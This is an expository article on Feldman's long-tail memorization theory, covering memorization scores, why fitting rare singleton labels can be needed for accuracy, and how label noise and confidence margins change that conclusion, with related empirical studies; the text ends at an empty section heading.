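# Long-tail memorization theory and the difficulty of separating wrong labels from rare knowledge

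## What does it mean for a model to memorize a label?

Long-tail memorization theory explains why accurate classifiers fit training labels that appear to carry no useful information, including wrong labels. Feldman (2019) proposed it in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* for data in which many kinds of example are individually rare but together make up a large share of the whole. Feldman proved that, on such data, an algorithm that fails to fit the examples it has seen only once falls short of the best achievable accuracy. But when an algorithm has seen a kind of example only once, it often can't tell whether that example is rare but useful, a useless outlier, or an annotator's mistake. A rule that stops it from fitting mistakes may therefore also stop it from learning rare knowledge.

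### Training accuracy, test accuracy and the gap between them

Suppose someone collects 50,000 photographs of animals and pays annotators to give each one a single label, such as "cat", "dog" or "bird". A learning algorithm takes this training set and returns a classifier, a function that assigns a label to any photograph. Training accuracy is the share of the 50,000 photographs on which the classifier's output matches the recorded label. Test accuracy is the same share on photographs not used in training. The generalization gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy. The theory behind these measures assumes that training and test photographs are independent draws from a single distribution. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call that a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, though the puzzle described below does not depend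 on it.

A classifier that fits every recorded label interpolates the data. Some of those labels will be wrong, and these errors are called label noise. Random noise affects examples independently, as when a tired annotator occasionally hits the wrong key, so a random error usually contradicts the labels of similar examples. Systematic noise repeats one error across similar examples, as when an annotator who thinks bats are birds labels every bat "bird", so the wrong labels agree with each other.

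### Why the fitting of wrong labels was a puzzle

Classical statistical learning theory controls the generalization gap through capacity, a measure of how flexibly a family of classifiers can fit arbitrary labels. If capacity is low, training accuracy is a reasonable guide to test accuracy. If capacity is high, the usual remedy is regularization, a penalty or other constraint that makes the algorithm trade some fit for simplicity. Under either approach, fitting a wrong label is not worthwhile because it requires extra complexity and does not improve predictions on new photographs.

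Suppose labels are noisy enough that even the best possible classifier disagrees with a share *q* of new ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues show that a classifier with zero training error then has a gap of at least *q* between its training error and its error on new data, however large the training set. If *q* is 10%, no valid bound on the gap can fall below ten percentage points, so a theory that certifies classifiers by proving their gap is small cannot certify one that fits every training label.

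Practitioners interpolated their training data anyway. Feldman reported that on most image and text benchmarks of the time, deep networks reached 95 to 100% training accuracy, often with test accuracy of only 50 to 80%. Large datasets inevitably contain some wrong labels, and a model that fits its training data this closely also fits many of them.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the best-known demonstration that networks can memorize labels. They replaced every training label in standard image datasets with a random one and trained ordinary networks on the result without retuning them. Random labels have no connection to the images, so a network can get a training label right only by storing it. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, a small Inception network fitted 100% of the random labels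 and scored 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing would give. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted 100% of them, but it scored between 86% and 89% on the test set, depending on the regularization. On ImageNet, with over 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without regularization and 91.18% with two common regularizers, dropout and weight decay. Its test accuracy was about 0.1%, which is also chance level.

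Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of corrupted CIFAR-10 labels from none to all. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing. At intermediate levels, the networks had evidently learned from the remaining correct labels and memorized the wrong ones too.

One could reply that training reaches only a small and simple part of what a large network can express, so that its effective capacity is low after all. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the experiment blocks this reply. If the reachable classifiers were that simple, random labels would have produced high training error, and they did not. Nor does regularization carry the explanation. Switching off every regularizer on correctly labelled ImageNet cut test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, a heavy loss, but a long way from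 0.1%. (There was one exception on the other side: AlexNet, an older network, failed to fit random CIFAR-10 labels once weight decay was on.)

Researchers have not agreed on a solution to this puzzle. Most proposals hold that the training algorithm tends to select simple classifiers from those that fit the data perfectly, but Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects this sort of simplicity to accuracy on new data. Feldman objected instead that the work on interpolation proves fitting every training example can be harmless, but doesn't explain why the best classifiers on so many datasets do so, since some algorithms that do not interpolate do at least as well on the problems it studies.

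Networks hold information about individual examples even when all their training labels are correct. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer normally on ImageNet and gave each image a second, random label out of 100,000. A single extra layer learned to predict these random labels from the network's final features with about 70% accuracy, while the rest of the network received no training signal from them. The same layer failed on the features of an untrained network, so the information came from training on the real task. This is good evidence that the features distinguish individual images, but it does not establish that the network needs such information to get any particular class label right. Establishing that requires a definition of memorization tied to the label itself.

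### The memorization score

Feldman supplied one. Let $S$ be a training set of $n$ examples, let $(x_i, y_i)$ be the $i$-th example with its recorded label, and let $S^{\setminus i}$ be the same set without it. For a learning algorithm $A$, the memorization score is

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

Training is partly random, for instance in the network's starting weights, so repeated runs on the same data produce different classifiers $h$. An example's memorization score is the probability that $h$ predicts its recorded label when the example is in the training set, minus the probability that $h$ predicts that label when the example is left out.

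For example, an annotator might mislabel a clear photograph of a tabby cat as "dog". If the classifier labels it "dog" in 98% of training runs that include the photograph and 3% of runs that don't, the score is 0.98 − 0.03 = 0.95. For a similar tabby correctly labeled "cat", the classifier might predict "cat" in 100% of runs with the photograph and 99% without it, for a score of 0.01. Feldman counts a label as memorized when its score exceeds a fixed constant, such as 0.5.

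It follows from the definition that the error on an example after training on it equals the error after training without it, minus the memorization score. For the false "dog" label, that is 97% − 95% = 2%. An algorithm that cannot predict a label from the rest of the data can therefore fit that label only by memorizing it.

A low score can arise in two ways. The model may be able to predict the label from the other photographs, as with the ordinary tabby. Or the algorithm may fail to fit the label even when the photograph is in the training set. For example, a heavily regularized procedure that calls the mislabelled cat a dog in 4% of runs trained with the photograph and 3% of runs trained without it also produces a score of 0.01.

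The score measures how much the fit depends on that one example, not whether the recorded label is true, so it tracks error only where errors are isolated. Suppose the annotator who confuses bats with birds has marked 400 bats "bird". If one is left out of training, the model can still learn the same mistake from the other 399, so each wrong label can score close to zero. Memorization scores can therefore miss systematic noise even when they expose random noise.

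Computing memorization scores directly from the definition requires retraining the model many times for each example, which means millions of runs for 50,000 examples. The published scores for real datasets are estimates from a method that takes less computation.

### Why the average score equals the generalization gap

The average score over a training set, in expectation over the draw of that set, equals the expected generalization gap. The proof takes a few lines. Average the first probability in the definition over all $n$ examples and the result is training accuracy. In the second probability, a classifier trained on the other $n-1$ examples faces one it has not seen. That example came from the same distribution as the rest, so for this classifier it is simply a test example, and the average is expected test accuracy after training on $n-1$ examples. Subtracting, and writing the result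 in terms of error, gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[\mathrm{err}_P(A,S')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[\mathrm{err}_S(A,S)\big],$$

where $S'$ is a training set of $n-1$ examples, $\mathrm{err}_P$ is error on new data and $\mathrm{err}_S$ is training error. (Feldman's lemma prints the two terms on the right in the opposite order, a slip of sign.) Training on $n-1$ examples instead of $n$ makes a negligible difference in practice.

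So a network with 98% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy has an average score of about 0.28. Because no score exceeds 1, at least 28% of the labels, or about 14,000 in a set of 50,000, must have scores above zero. The regularized network on randomly labelled ImageNet has an average score of about 0.91.

Earlier researchers often defined memorization as the gap itself, and so equated it with overfitting. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, reject this definition, partly because the gap is an average and doesn't show which examples a model memorized. They also reserve "overfitting" for the stage of training when performance on new data starts to get worse. A model can have a wide gap, and hence many memorized labels, while its test accuracy is still rising.

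### Memorizing a label and reciting a text

In writing about language models, "memorization" often means reproducing training text word for word. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the competing definitions. One of them, *k*-eidetic memorization, comes from privacy research and counts a string as memorized if it appears in at most *k* training examples and some prompt can make the model produce it. This definition tests what a single trained model can produce, whereas Feldman's score compares models trained with and without an example.

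Either kind of memorization can occur without the other. A classifier that has memorized the label "bird" for a photograph cannot reproduce the photograph. A language model that recites a famous speech found in thousands of its training documents would recite it just as well if any one of those documents were removed, so no single copy has a high memorization score. Counterfactual memorization, also on Wei and colleagues' list, applies Feldman's subtraction to text. It replaces "predicts the recorded label" with a measure such as the share of next words (strictly, tokens) that the model predicts correctly.

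### Rare, odd and wrong examples

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, which are groups of similar examples that share a label. The class "bird", for example, includes many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. Subpopulations depend on how the algorithm represents images, so they may not match any category a person would name. Some contribute thousands of photographs to the training set. When subpopulation frequencies are long-tailed, a great many contribute exactly one, called a singleton.

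Four photographs from the imaginary collection illustrate the cases, with invented percentages.

| Photograph | Recorded label | Runs predicting that label, photograph included | Same, photograph left out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat on a sofa (typical) | cat | 100% | 99% | 0.01 |
| Nightjar camouflaged on dead leaves (atypical) | bird | 97% | 6% | 0.91 |
| Bird smeared across a wet windscreen (outlier) | bird | 96% | 5% | 0.91 |
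| Tabby cat on a rug (mislabelled) | dog | 98% | 3% | 0.95 |

Pictures like the nightjar turn up about once in 50,000, a frequency of one in *n*. The next 50,000 photographs will contain about one more, and a classifier that has memorized the nightjar's label has a good chance of labelling it correctly. The nightjar is an atypical example, meaning one that is correctly labelled and rare but still common enough to matter. The windscreen bird is also correctly labelled, but it is an outlier, of a kind so rare that the classifier may never see another, and memorizing its label gains almost nothing. Both are singletons. The algorithm has seen only one of each kind, so it cannot tell which kind will appear again. Feldman's argument that good accuracy requires memorizing both starts from this uncertainty.

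Thousands of other tabbies are labelled correctly, so the rest of the data indicates that the "dog" label is wrong. A wrong label is harder to detect on an example that is the only one of its kind. If the collection's only colugo, a gliding mammal, is labelled "bird", there are no other colugos to reveal the error. Usynin and colleagues describe mislabelled examples as statistically indistinguishable, at training time, from useful examples of rare subpopulations, which is fair for the colugo but too strong for the tabby.

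Real scores show the same mixture. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, examined images from standard datasets, including ImageNet's "bobsled" class. Some of the images with scores near 0 were clearly typical, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. *APEX* (2026), drawing on earlier work by D'souza and colleagues, distinguishes rare examples from wrong ones by whether more data would reduce the uncertainty about them, as it would for a valid rare example but not for noise. More nightjars would settle the matter, but the algorithm has only one. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in a survey titled *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, separate three things that are often called the "long tail": classes with few examples, atypical examples within a class, and noise. They criticize existing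 work for conflating the last two, and warn that privacy methods that suppress the memorization of noise also discard the atypical examples needed to treat small groups fairly.

Fitting every high-scoring label would make the model learn the false "dog" along with the correct label for the nightjar, and fitting none of them would lose both. Can a learning algorithm avoid fitting wrong labels and still fit the rare correct ones?

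## Why can good accuracy require memorizing rare examples?

Suppose for now that every recorded label is correct. The only uncertainty about a singleton is then whether its kind will appear again. Using a deliberately simple model of classification, Feldman calculated that an algorithm can lose several percentage points of accuracy on average by not fitting singletons.

### The model

The model has $N$ points, with no distance defined between them. Each point stands for a whole subpopulation, so every photograph of a camouflaged nightjar counts as the same point, and a training set can contain the same point many times.

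The true labels come from a random function $f$. The algorithm is given the distribution $\mathcal{F}$ from which $f$ is drawn, but not $f$ itself. When $\mathcal{F}$ is varied enough, the labels of some points are little help in predicting the labels of others. In the extreme case, each label is an independent coin flip, and the algorithm can do no better than chance on a point it wasn't trained on.

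The frequencies are also random. Each point gets a frequency drawn at random from a list $\pi$ of possible frequencies, independently of the other points, and the frequencies are then rescaled to add up to 1. Rescaling changes them slightly, so the formulas below use $\bar\pi$, the distribution of a single point's frequency after rescaling. This setup represents someone who knows that a few kinds of example are common and a great many are rare, but doesn't know in advance which are which.

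The training set consists of $n$ independent draws. Feldman compares an algorithm's expected error on a new draw with $\mathrm{opt}$, the lowest expected error that any algorithm could reach from the same data. This standard is easier to meet than that of a perfect classifier, because $\mathrm{opt}$ can be high when most kinds are missing from the training set.

### The theorem

Fix a training set $Z$. Let $\mathrm{errn}_Z(A,\ell)$ be the expected number of points that occur exactly $\ell$ times in $Z$ and that algorithm $A$ nevertheless gets wrong after training. Feldman's main theorem states that for every algorithm and every training set,

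$$\overline{\mathrm{err}}(\pi,\mathcal{F},A\mid Z)\;\ge\;\mathrm{opt}(\pi,\mathcal{F}\mid Z)+\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\tau_\ell\cdot\mathrm{errn}_Z(A,\ell).$$

The left side is the algorithm's expected error given $Z$. Each point it has seen $\ell$ times and failed to fit adds $\tau_\ell$ to that error. For singletons the price is

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim\bar\pi}\big[\alpha^{2}(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim\bar\pi}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}.$$

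$\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a point, given that it appeared once in the $n$ draws. A point of frequency $\alpha$ appears in a given draw and in none of the other $n-1$ with probability $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$. By Bayes' rule, seeing the point once reweights its possible frequencies by this factor, and $\tau_1$ is the average of $\alpha$ under the new weights. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, restate $\tau_1$ as the probability that a new test example comes from the same subpopulation as a given singleton.

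The proof starts by writing the expected error as a sum over points. Each point contributes the probability that the classifier gets it wrong, times the point's expected frequency given the training set. The two can be multiplied because a label carries no information about how common its point is, so frequencies and labels are independent both before and after conditioning on the training set. A point's expected frequency then depends only on how many times it occurred in the training set, and equals $\tau_\ell$ for a point seen $\ell$ times.

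The best algorithm fits every label in the training set, which makes the terms for those points zero. For points outside the training set, it predicts the most probable label under $\mathcal{F}$, and no algorithm can do better there. Subtracting the best algorithm's error from the error of $A$ leaves at least the sum in the theorem. Every singleton has the same expected frequency, so the increase in expected error doesn't depend on which singletons an algorithm skips.

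The theorem is about fitting labels, which requires memorization only when a label can't be predicted from the rest of the data. Feldman gives two reasons why this might happen. The labelling may be so irregular that the other examples don't determine the label, or a simple rule may exist that no feasible computation can find, as with a pseudorandom function.

### Two frequencies

A simple example shows why failing to memorize rare examples can reduce accuracy. Suppose half of all photographs belong to kinds that each have frequency $1/n$, and the other half to kinds that each have frequency $1/n^2$. There must then be $n/2$ kinds in the first group and $n^2/2$ in the second. With $n=50{,}000$, that is 25,000 kinds in the first group and 1.25 billion in the second.

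| | Atypical kinds | Outlier kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 25,000 | 1.25 billion |
| Frequency of each | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 2.5 billion |
| Share of all photographs | 50% | 50% |
| Expected singletons in the training set | 9,200 (0.18*n*) | 25,000 (0.5*n*) |

An atypical kind appears exactly once with probability $(1-1/n)^{n-1}$, which is about $1/e$, or 0.37. There are $n/2$ atypical kinds, so about $0.18n$ of them are expected to appear exactly once. An outlier kind appears once with probability of about $1/n$, and there are $n^2/2$ outlier kinds, so about $0.5n$ of them are expected to appear once.

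About 34,200 of the 50,000 training photographs are therefore singletons, and 9,200 of these, or 27%, belong to kinds that matter. The outliers' own frequency is too small to register, so $\tau_1$ is about $0.27/n$. Now let an algorithm get half of the training set wrong, all of it singletons. It loses $0.5n\times 0.27/n$, or a little over 13 percentage points of accuracy, compared with the best algorithm. (The best algorithm is itself wrong about 34% of the time if there are two equally likely classes, because 68% of new photographs belong to kinds it has never seen.)

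An algorithm given the frequencies could leave the 25,000 outliers unfitted and make less than one extra mistake per 50,000 new photographs. The number of unfitted labels is the same in both cases, so the entire 13-point difference comes from not being able to identify which singletons are the outliers.

### A Zipf distribution

Real frequencies don't fall into two groups. Feldman's other example uses the Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$, with $N$ and $n$ both equal to 50,000. Singletons make up about 17% of the training set, and each one that an algorithm fails to fit adds about $0.47/n$ to its expected error. With ten equally common classes, an algorithm that guesses on singletons gets nine tenths of them wrong. Its excess error is about $0.17\times 0.9\times 0.47$, or 7 percentage points above the optimum of about 15%. With two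 classes, a guess is right half the time, and the excess error is 4 points above the optimum of 8.5%.

The rarest kind in this distribution has a frequency of $0.09/n$. If we assumed every singleton was that rare, we would estimate its value at less than a fifth of the true average.

How well these figures apply to real data depends on whether real subpopulations have such a tail. Feldman points to SUN, a benchmark for detecting objects in scenes, where human annotators recorded more detail than the class label. The number of examples per class in SUN is long-tailed. Within the classes "bus" and "person", the frequencies of different patterns of visible parts are long-tailed too. Subpopulations are harder to count when they are defined by how a network represents the data.

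### When the cost disappears

A long tail makes memorization worthwhile only if it has substantial weight at frequencies close to $1/n$. Feldman shows that $\tau_1$ is at least $1/(5n)$ times the share of the data in kinds with frequencies between $1/(3n)$ and $2/n$. The constant is loose, since in the two-frequency case the bound is only $0.1/n$ while the actual value is $0.27/n$.

A companion lemma describes when memorizing singletons barely helps. Suppose that no kind has a frequency between some tiny value $\theta$ and $t/n$, where $t$ is a moderate number that grows with the logarithm of $1/\theta$. Then $\tau_1$ is at most $2\theta$. For example, take $n=50{,}000$ again and let half the photographs belong to kinds rarer than one in 5 billion and the other half to kinds more common than one in 2,000. Half of the training set consists of singletons, yet an algorithm that fits none of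 them loses at most $1/n$ in accuracy. A kind with a frequency of one in 2,000 appears about 25 times in 50,000 draws and practically never just once. Any singleton is therefore almost certainly an outlier, which removes the uncertainty that made memorizing it useful.

This case also shows why the classical theory is a poor guide to the tail. Bounds based on standard measures of capacity and stability, computed from a training set, increase by about $1/n$ for each label that an algorithm memorizes. Such a bound must hold even when all the singletons are outliers, because nothing in the data rules that out. Feldman notes that anyone who used such a bound to decide how many labels to memorize would fit no singletons. In the two-frequency example, that would substantially reduce accuracy.

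The critical frequency changes with the size of the dataset. If there are $N$ equally common subpopulations and $n=N$ examples, Brown and colleagues calculate that about 37% of the examples are singletons, each worth $1/n$ in accuracy. Once $n$ grows well past $N\log N$, singletons disappear and the argument no longer applies. In a Zipf tail with a very large number of subpopulations, however, collecting more data adds examples similar to earlier singletons but also brings in rarer subpopulations as new singletons.

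### From points to photographs

The bare model treats every nightjar as the same point, so an algorithm that learns one nightjar's label gets the next one right. Two real photographs are never identical, so fitting one matters only if it affects predictions on similar photographs. If someone changed a trained classifier's output on only its 50,000 training images, its training accuracy would collapse but its test accuracy would stay the same.

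Feldman calls this condition subpopulation coupling. For a training example whose subpopulation occurs $\ell$ times in the training set, it compares the distribution of labels that the trained classifier may give the example with the distribution of labels it may give a random new member of the same subpopulation. The algorithm is coupled with strength $\lambda_\ell$ if the two distributions differ by at most $1-\lambda_\ell$ in total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any event. The theorem then holds for continuous data, with each $\tau_\ell$ replaced by $\lambda_\ell\tau_\ell$. Perfect coupling ($\lambda_1=1$) leaves the added error from an unfitted singleton unchanged. At $\lambda_1=0.5$, the guaranteed loss in the ten-class Zipf example falls from 7 points to 3.5. The extension assumes that subpopulations don't overlap and that each has a single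 label, although a small overlap does little harm.

Some simple algorithms provably meet the condition. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new photograph the label of the most similar training photograph, so the coupling is perfect if every member of a subpopulation is closer to the other members than to any outsider. Feldman also proves strong coupling for linear classifiers that separate the classes by a wide margin, provided that examples from different subpopulations point in nearly perpendicular directions. In the worked example, where the subpopulations are balls around random centres, on the order of $n^2$ dimensions are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 50,000 photographs that means billions of dimensions, far more than the final layer of any ordinary image network has. Fewer may be enough, but the proof doesn't cover real networks. Feldman instead argues by analogy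 that the last hidden layer of a trained network behaves somewhat like a nearest-neighbour rule and somewhat like a linear classifier.

Brown and colleagues trained a small network with a single hidden layer until it fitted 500 synthetic examples of 1,000 bits each. The examples were drawn from 500 equally common subpopulations, each with its own label. On new examples from subpopulations that had appeared once in training, the network was wrong 6.0% of the time. Its prediction therefore carried over from the one training example to new members in 94% of cases, which puts the average $\lambda_1$ at about 0.94. Logistic regression, a linear method, had a lower error of 2.7%. The data were arranged so that one example was enough to identify a subpopulation. The result shows that ordinary gradient training can produce strong coupling when the clusters are clean, but it gives little evidence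 about how clean the clusters are in photographs.

Whether memorizing a rare example helps also depends on the network's architecture. In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) trained networks to add up the values of three small images, most of them handwritten digits. They included ten characters from other alphabets, each with a value from 0 to 9 and each appearing in only one training example. At test time, two of these characters appeared together. Networks that processed the three images separately before combining the results had test losses between 0.14 and 0.18. A network that mixed the images from its first layer fitted the training set almost as closely, with a training loss of 0.002, but its test loss was 23. This test is harsher than coupling requires, because the characters reappeared in new combinations, but it shows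 that a network can fit a rare example and gain nothing from it.

Becker and colleagues offer indirect support from natural images. They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with images removed from some classes, and added a penalty that stopped the network from memorizing individual images. The network then failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while larger classes sometimes improved. We would expect this if memorizing images helps the network classify new images of the same class. But a class of 79 images is much larger than a singleton, and such a strong penalty could harm small classes in other ways.

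### Rare groups and rare combinations

*Long-Tail Theory Under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) uses film reviews to model rare examples that form their own cluster. The model scores each review by its number of positive phrases minus its number of negative ones. Positive reviews gather around some value $\mu$ and most negative reviews around $-\mu$. A few negative reviews praise a film's promise at length before condemning the result, and these gather around $3\mu$, beyond the positive ones. A linear classifier has a single cut-off, so it cannot label both ends of the scale negative. If a share $p$ of negative reviews are typical, its error never falls much below $(1-p)/2$, or 5% at $p=0.9$, however far apart the groups lie and however much data it has. A classifier that fits a separate cluster to the odd reviews can bring its error close to zero. The difference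 between the two classifiers' errors shrinks towards zero as the odd reviews become rarer.

This result concerns fitting a rare group, which is a weaker requirement than memorizing an individual label. With $p=0.9$ and 50,000 reviews, the odd group has about 2,500 members, so leaving one out would change nothing. The group shrinks to a single example only when $1-p$ is around $1/n$, and the lower limit on error then drops to around $1/n$ too. Large losses in Feldman's theorem come from thousands of such groups together. Bolatov and colleagues point out that Feldman's theorem gives a lower limit on error but no conditions under which learning from such data works. They use their second classifier to give some conditions that guarantee success for this one model.

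Zhou and colleagues found a further benefit of memorization. In Feldman's original model, memorizing a singleton helps only when its own subpopulation appears again. In Zhou and colleagues' model, each example is a handful of features from a very large set, some common and most rare, and the target is a weighted sum of the features present. Many training examples contain only common features, and together they determine those features' weights. Suppose an example has a target of 7, its common features account for 5, and it contains one feature never seen elsewhere. If the target is exact, the new feature's weight must be 2. An algorithm that fits the example exactly will recover that weight from a single occurrence.

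The model can then predict correctly on an example that combines several such features, even though no training example combined them. With noisy targets, the squared error on a combination of $t$ features seen once each grows in proportion to $t$ times the noise variance, up to a logarithmic factor. In the digit-adding experiment, strong weight decay raised the training loss of the simplest separate-image network only from 0.0004 to 0.0245, but raised its test loss from 0.18 to 2.87. When a task allows such recombination, $\tau_1$ underestimates the value of a rare example. The theorem covers only linear models, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the same mechanism can do harm when a rare feature has a wrong label or appeared alongside something else by chance.

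### Memorizing the whole example

Brown and colleagues proved that for some tasks the algorithm has to remember most of an example as well as its label. They measured memorization as the information that an observer who already knows the true data distribution can learn about the training set from the trained model. This information is specific to the sample, so it doesn't help with prediction in general.

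In one of their tasks, each subpopulation fixes a few of the $d$ bits in its examples, and the rest are random. After seeing a single example, an algorithm cannot tell which bits are fixed. To recognise the next member of the subpopulation, it must compare as many bits as it can, so it has to store information about the irrelevant ones. With $n$ examples, every algorithm close to the best achievable accuracy retains on the order of $nd$ bits, a constant fraction of the training set. In another task, a deliberately simplified version of language modelling, the algorithm sees the beginning of a hidden string and must later predict a bit at an unknown position. As accuracy on this task approaches the optimum, the model must retain practically everything about the singletons.

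Simple attacks can also recover the stored bits. Using only the label and the model's outputs, the better of two attacks recovered 97.7% of the bits of singletons from the small network described above, and essentially all of them from logistic regression. In one training run, the network stored singletons well before it could use them to label new examples. After about 750 of its 2,000 updates, it held nearly 90% of their bits but still mislabelled almost every new example from the same subpopulations.

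Brown and colleagues assume that subpopulations are independent, which they call a significant simplification for language or images. Their bound also relies on having one example per subpopulation. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) removed the one-example restriction in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*. They studied how much information an algorithm must retain to tell members of a cluster from background, given $k$ examples of the cluster in $d$ dimensions, with the difficulty set so that even one example allows good accuracy. For Gaussian clusters, it must retain at least on the order of $d/k$ bits. For $k$ up to about $\sqrt d$, a simple method comes within a logarithmic factor of this bound. It averages the $k$ examples, which cancels much of the noise, and keeps only about $d/k$ coordinates of the average. In the fixed-bits task of Brown and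 colleagues, the number of bits required falls much faster, to a quarter with each additional example.

The same bounds extend to a long-tailed mixture of clusters, where each cluster adds to the total according to how many examples it has. Singletons add the most, and the contribution shrinks gradually as clusters get larger, so an algorithm that has seen a kind three times still needs to retain something about those three examples. Feldman and colleagues suggest that this is relevant to language models, which classify contexts by their next token and represent similar contexts as nearby points, so that a rare topic is in effect a small cluster. This is a reason to expect similar behaviour in language models, but the theorem itself covers only Gaussian and Boolean clusters.

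### Does the result depend on the assumed prior?

The benchmark $\mathrm{opt}$ is an average over frequencies drawn from a prior that Feldman chose. A sceptic could object that only accuracy on the one distribution that produced the data matters, and that an algorithm could fall short of $\mathrm{opt}$ and still do very well on that distribution.

A theorem showing that accurate learning requires memorization has to average over possible data distributions, so that the algorithm lacks some information about the distribution in advance. For any single distribution, an algorithm with the right classifier built in can ignore its training data, memorize nothing and make no mistakes. Brown and colleagues make this point about their own bounds.

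The result also depends less on the prior over frequencies, $\pi$, than the objection supposes. Fitting every observed label is optimal for any $\pi$, and $\pi$ determines only how much an algorithm loses by not doing so. The inequality holds for each training set separately, so it applies even when the sample is favorable.

A stronger, worst-case version of this result would fix the frequencies in advance and leave only their assignment to points unknown. Feldman expected similar results to hold there but left them for future work. A weak form follows from the average-case result because an average cannot exceed the largest value averaged, an argument Brown and colleagues use for their own result. So for any algorithm that leaves many singletons unfitted, there is some set of frequencies and labels on which it does worse than the optimal algorithm by at least the average loss. We can't tell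 from this argument whether ImageNet is such a case.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that a singleton's appearance contains no clue to its frequency. Photographs often do contain such clues. A bird smeared across a wet windscreen looks like a one-off accident, while a nightjar on dead leaves looks like normal behavior for the species. An algorithm that could use these clues would expect the first kind of picture to be rarer and could leave it unfitted with little loss of accuracy. In the two-frequency example, perfect clues reduce the accuracy lost by leaving 25,000 labels unfitted from 13 points to almost zero. Real clues are imperfect, so the actual loss for a given dataset lies somewhere between.

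The optimal algorithm does rely on the prior over labels, $\mathcal{F}$. It uses $\mathcal{F}$ to guess the labels of kinds it has never seen and, when some recorded labels may be wrong, to determine which labels are worth fitting.

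## When is it right to fit a label that may be wrong?

Fitting a singleton achieves nothing if its kind never appears again. When annotators make mistakes, its label may also be wrong, and fitting it then makes the classifier wrong whenever that kind does appear. Feldman extended the theorem to data with labeling errors by weighting each singleton by how credible its label is.

### The theorem with wrong labels

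A function $f$ still gives the correct label of every point, but the training labels now come from a second function $\tilde f$, derived from $f$ by a process that can introduce errors and may be random. The algorithm is given the rate and type of these errors, but not which labels are wrong. Accuracy on new data still means agreement with the true labels.

Take a singleton $x_i$ with recorded label $y_i$, and let $p_i(y)$ be the probability that its true label is $y$, given the whole training set $Z$, including the recorded label itself. The confidence margin is

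$$\mathrm{conf}(Z,i,\mathcal{F})=\max\Big\{0,\;p_i(y_i)-\max_{y\neq y_i}p_i(y)\Big\}.$$

If the nightjar's label "bird" is correct with probability 92% and the next most probable label has 3%, the margin is 0.89. If some other label is more probable than the recorded one, the margin is zero. (Feldman's paper prints "min" in place of the first "max". With "min" the margin could never be positive, and the theorem would have no content.)

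The theorem then states that for every algorithm $A$ and every training set $Z$,

$$\overline{\mathrm{err}}(\pi,\mathcal{F},A\mid Z)\;\ge\;\mathrm{opt}(\pi,\mathcal{F}\mid Z)+\tau_1\sum_{i:\,x_i\text{ singleton}}\mathrm{conf}(Z,i,\mathcal{F})\cdot\Pr_{h\sim A(Z)}[h(x_i)\neq y_i].$$

Each unfitted singleton now raises the expected error by $\tau_1$, the expected frequency of its kind, multiplied by the singleton's confidence margin. With clean labels the margin is 1, so the increase is $\tau_1$, as before.

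The proof needs one new step. The optimal algorithm gives each point its most probable label, given all the data. If the recorded label is the most probable, an algorithm that predicts another label has a higher chance of error than the optimal algorithm. The increase is the difference between the two labels' probabilities, which is at least the margin. If a different label is the most probable, the margin is zero, and the bound adds no error for leaving the recorded label unfitted.

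### Random noise

The margin is easy to calculate for a simple kind of noise, which keeps the true label with probability $\kappa$ and otherwise draws a label uniformly from all $m$ classes, including the true one. Suppose also that, given the rest of the data, all $m$ classes are equally probable for the singleton before its label is observed.

If the true label is $y$, the process records $y$ with probability $\kappa+(1-\kappa)/m$. If the true label is any other class, it records $y$ with probability $(1-\kappa)/m$. These probabilities sum to 1 over the $m$ possible true labels, and the classes started out equally probable, so Bayes' rule gives the same values for the probability that each class is the true label once $y$ is recorded. The confidence margin is the difference between the probability of $y$ and that of any other class, which is exactly $\kappa$.

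With ten classes, the figures are as follows.

| $\kappa$ | Recorded label is correct | Each other label is correct | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 91% | 1% | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 5% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 9% | 0.1 |

In the last row, 81% of the labels are wrong. The recorded label is still the best single guess, but using it improves accuracy less than it would with clean labels. In the ten-class Zipf example, an algorithm that guesses on singletons instead of fitting their labels loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy with clean labels, at least 3.6 at $\kappa=0.5$, and only 0.7 at $\kappa=0.1$. Feldman concludes that an accurate algorithm has to memorize even noisy labels as long as $\kappa$ stays above some fixed constant.

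### A good policy can include bad labels

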